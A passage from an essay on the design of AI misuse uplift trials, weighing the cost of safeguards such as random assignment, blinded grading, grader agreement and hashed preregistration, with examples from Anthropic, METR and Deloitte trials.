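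Budget explains only part of the differences between trials. Active Site had a large budget and reported nearly everything, but METR also handled assignment well in a trial of only 16 developers.

### Whether the safeguards are worth their cost

Most of what is missing from the tables isn't sensitive. An attacker learns nothing from the fact that a computer assigned the participants or that graders had an intraclass correlation of 0.6. Secrecy is the most obvious reason to publish little about a misuse study, and it does apply to the plans and the rubric, which could help an attacker. Each additional grader is also another person who reads them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that developers show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from it. This works for rubrics and example answers.

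A company can preregister a trial without revealing anything dangerous to the public. It can write down its thresholds and analysis plan, then publish only a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the document. Changing even one word would produce a different hash, so an auditor who later sees the plan can confirm that nobody has altered it.

Some safeguards take far more resources than others. Most teams cannot run 300 people per arm, and few experts are qualified to grade such plans. Adding a second grader takes relatively little work. If 30 participants each work for 16 hours and a grader needs three hours per plan, the participants' work takes 480 hours and a second set of scores takes 90. If that is still too much, the second grader can score a random sample from each arm.

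Companies also have to meet release schedules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes reports written under intense time pressure, and Anthropic runs its uplift trials on earlier versions of a model because the trials take so long. A six-month trial can't inform a decision due in three weeks. But a company that repeats the same trial for each new model can write one protocol and reuse it. Reusing a protocol would save time in later rounds, and would have prevented the changing time limits in Anthropic's virology trials.

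Demanding p < 0.005 from a trial with ten people per arm might hide a real danger. Blinding and concealment don't have this problem, because they don't make a trial less sensitive. If graders mark down work that looks AI-written, blinding them makes a real danger easier to detect.

Researchers can be cautious in how they act on an estimate without accepting a biased one. For Opus 4, a cautious company could compare its limit of 2.8 with the top of the interval, about 3.6, instead of the measured 2.53, and add safeguards because 3.6 is over the limit. Anthropic did something close to this. This only works if the interval reflects the estimate's real uncertainty, and it can't account for a bias that nobody has measured.

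Blinding arguably matters little in a single trial this small. In the invented trial, grader bias might plausibly shift the result by about a quarter of a point, while the margin of random error with nine people per arm would be about 1.8 points. A perfectly blinded trial of this size would be almost as uncertain as an unblinded one, so money is better spent on more participants than on elaborate ways of disguising AI text.

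Anthropic compares results across many models, often with the same firm grading them, so a bias the graders share would remain even though random errors tend to cancel out over a series of trials. The missing information about how participants were assigned to groups matters more, because a non-random split could produce a much larger error than a grader's preference for a writing style.

How rigorous a trial should be also depends on how the company uses the result. When Anthropic added safeguards for Opus 4, overestimating the uplift would have led to unnecessary restrictions, which it could later relax. In 2026, it used trials and expert judgement to argue that its models did not need the next level of safeguards. Underestimating the uplift in that case could leave a dangerous model with too little protection. Anthropic wrote in February that the margin for such conclusions was narrowing,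 which makes undocumented grading harder to defend than a year earlier.

### Safeguards that need no secrets and no extra participants

A team that already has 20 participants and several outside graders could add most of the missing safeguards within days:

| Safeguard | Extra work | What readers would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol everyone, then assign them in one random draw | A few minutes with a computer | Whether the groups differed at first only by chance |
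| Code and shuffle the plans before grading | A few hours | Whether graders saw any labels |
| Ask graders to guess the arm after locking the scores | One question per plan | How often style or content gave the arm away |
| Calculate agreement from scores that several graders already gave | One calculation | How much the result depends on who graded |
| Publish a dated threshold, or its hash | Less than an hour | Whether the threshold changed after the results |
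| Count who started and finished in each arm | One line in the report | Whether dropouts could have distorted the comparison |
| Ask control participants afterwards whether they used AI | One question per person | How far contamination may have hidden uplift |

Companies could still publish some of this information for trials they have already finished. Anthropic could publish how it formed its groups, what its ± figures mean and how closely its graders agreed. Deloitte could state whether its graders knew which plans came from people with Claude. Graders' guesses about which plans came from the AI group are harder to recover, because a grader who has since read the published results may remember which plans scored well and assume those came from the AI group.
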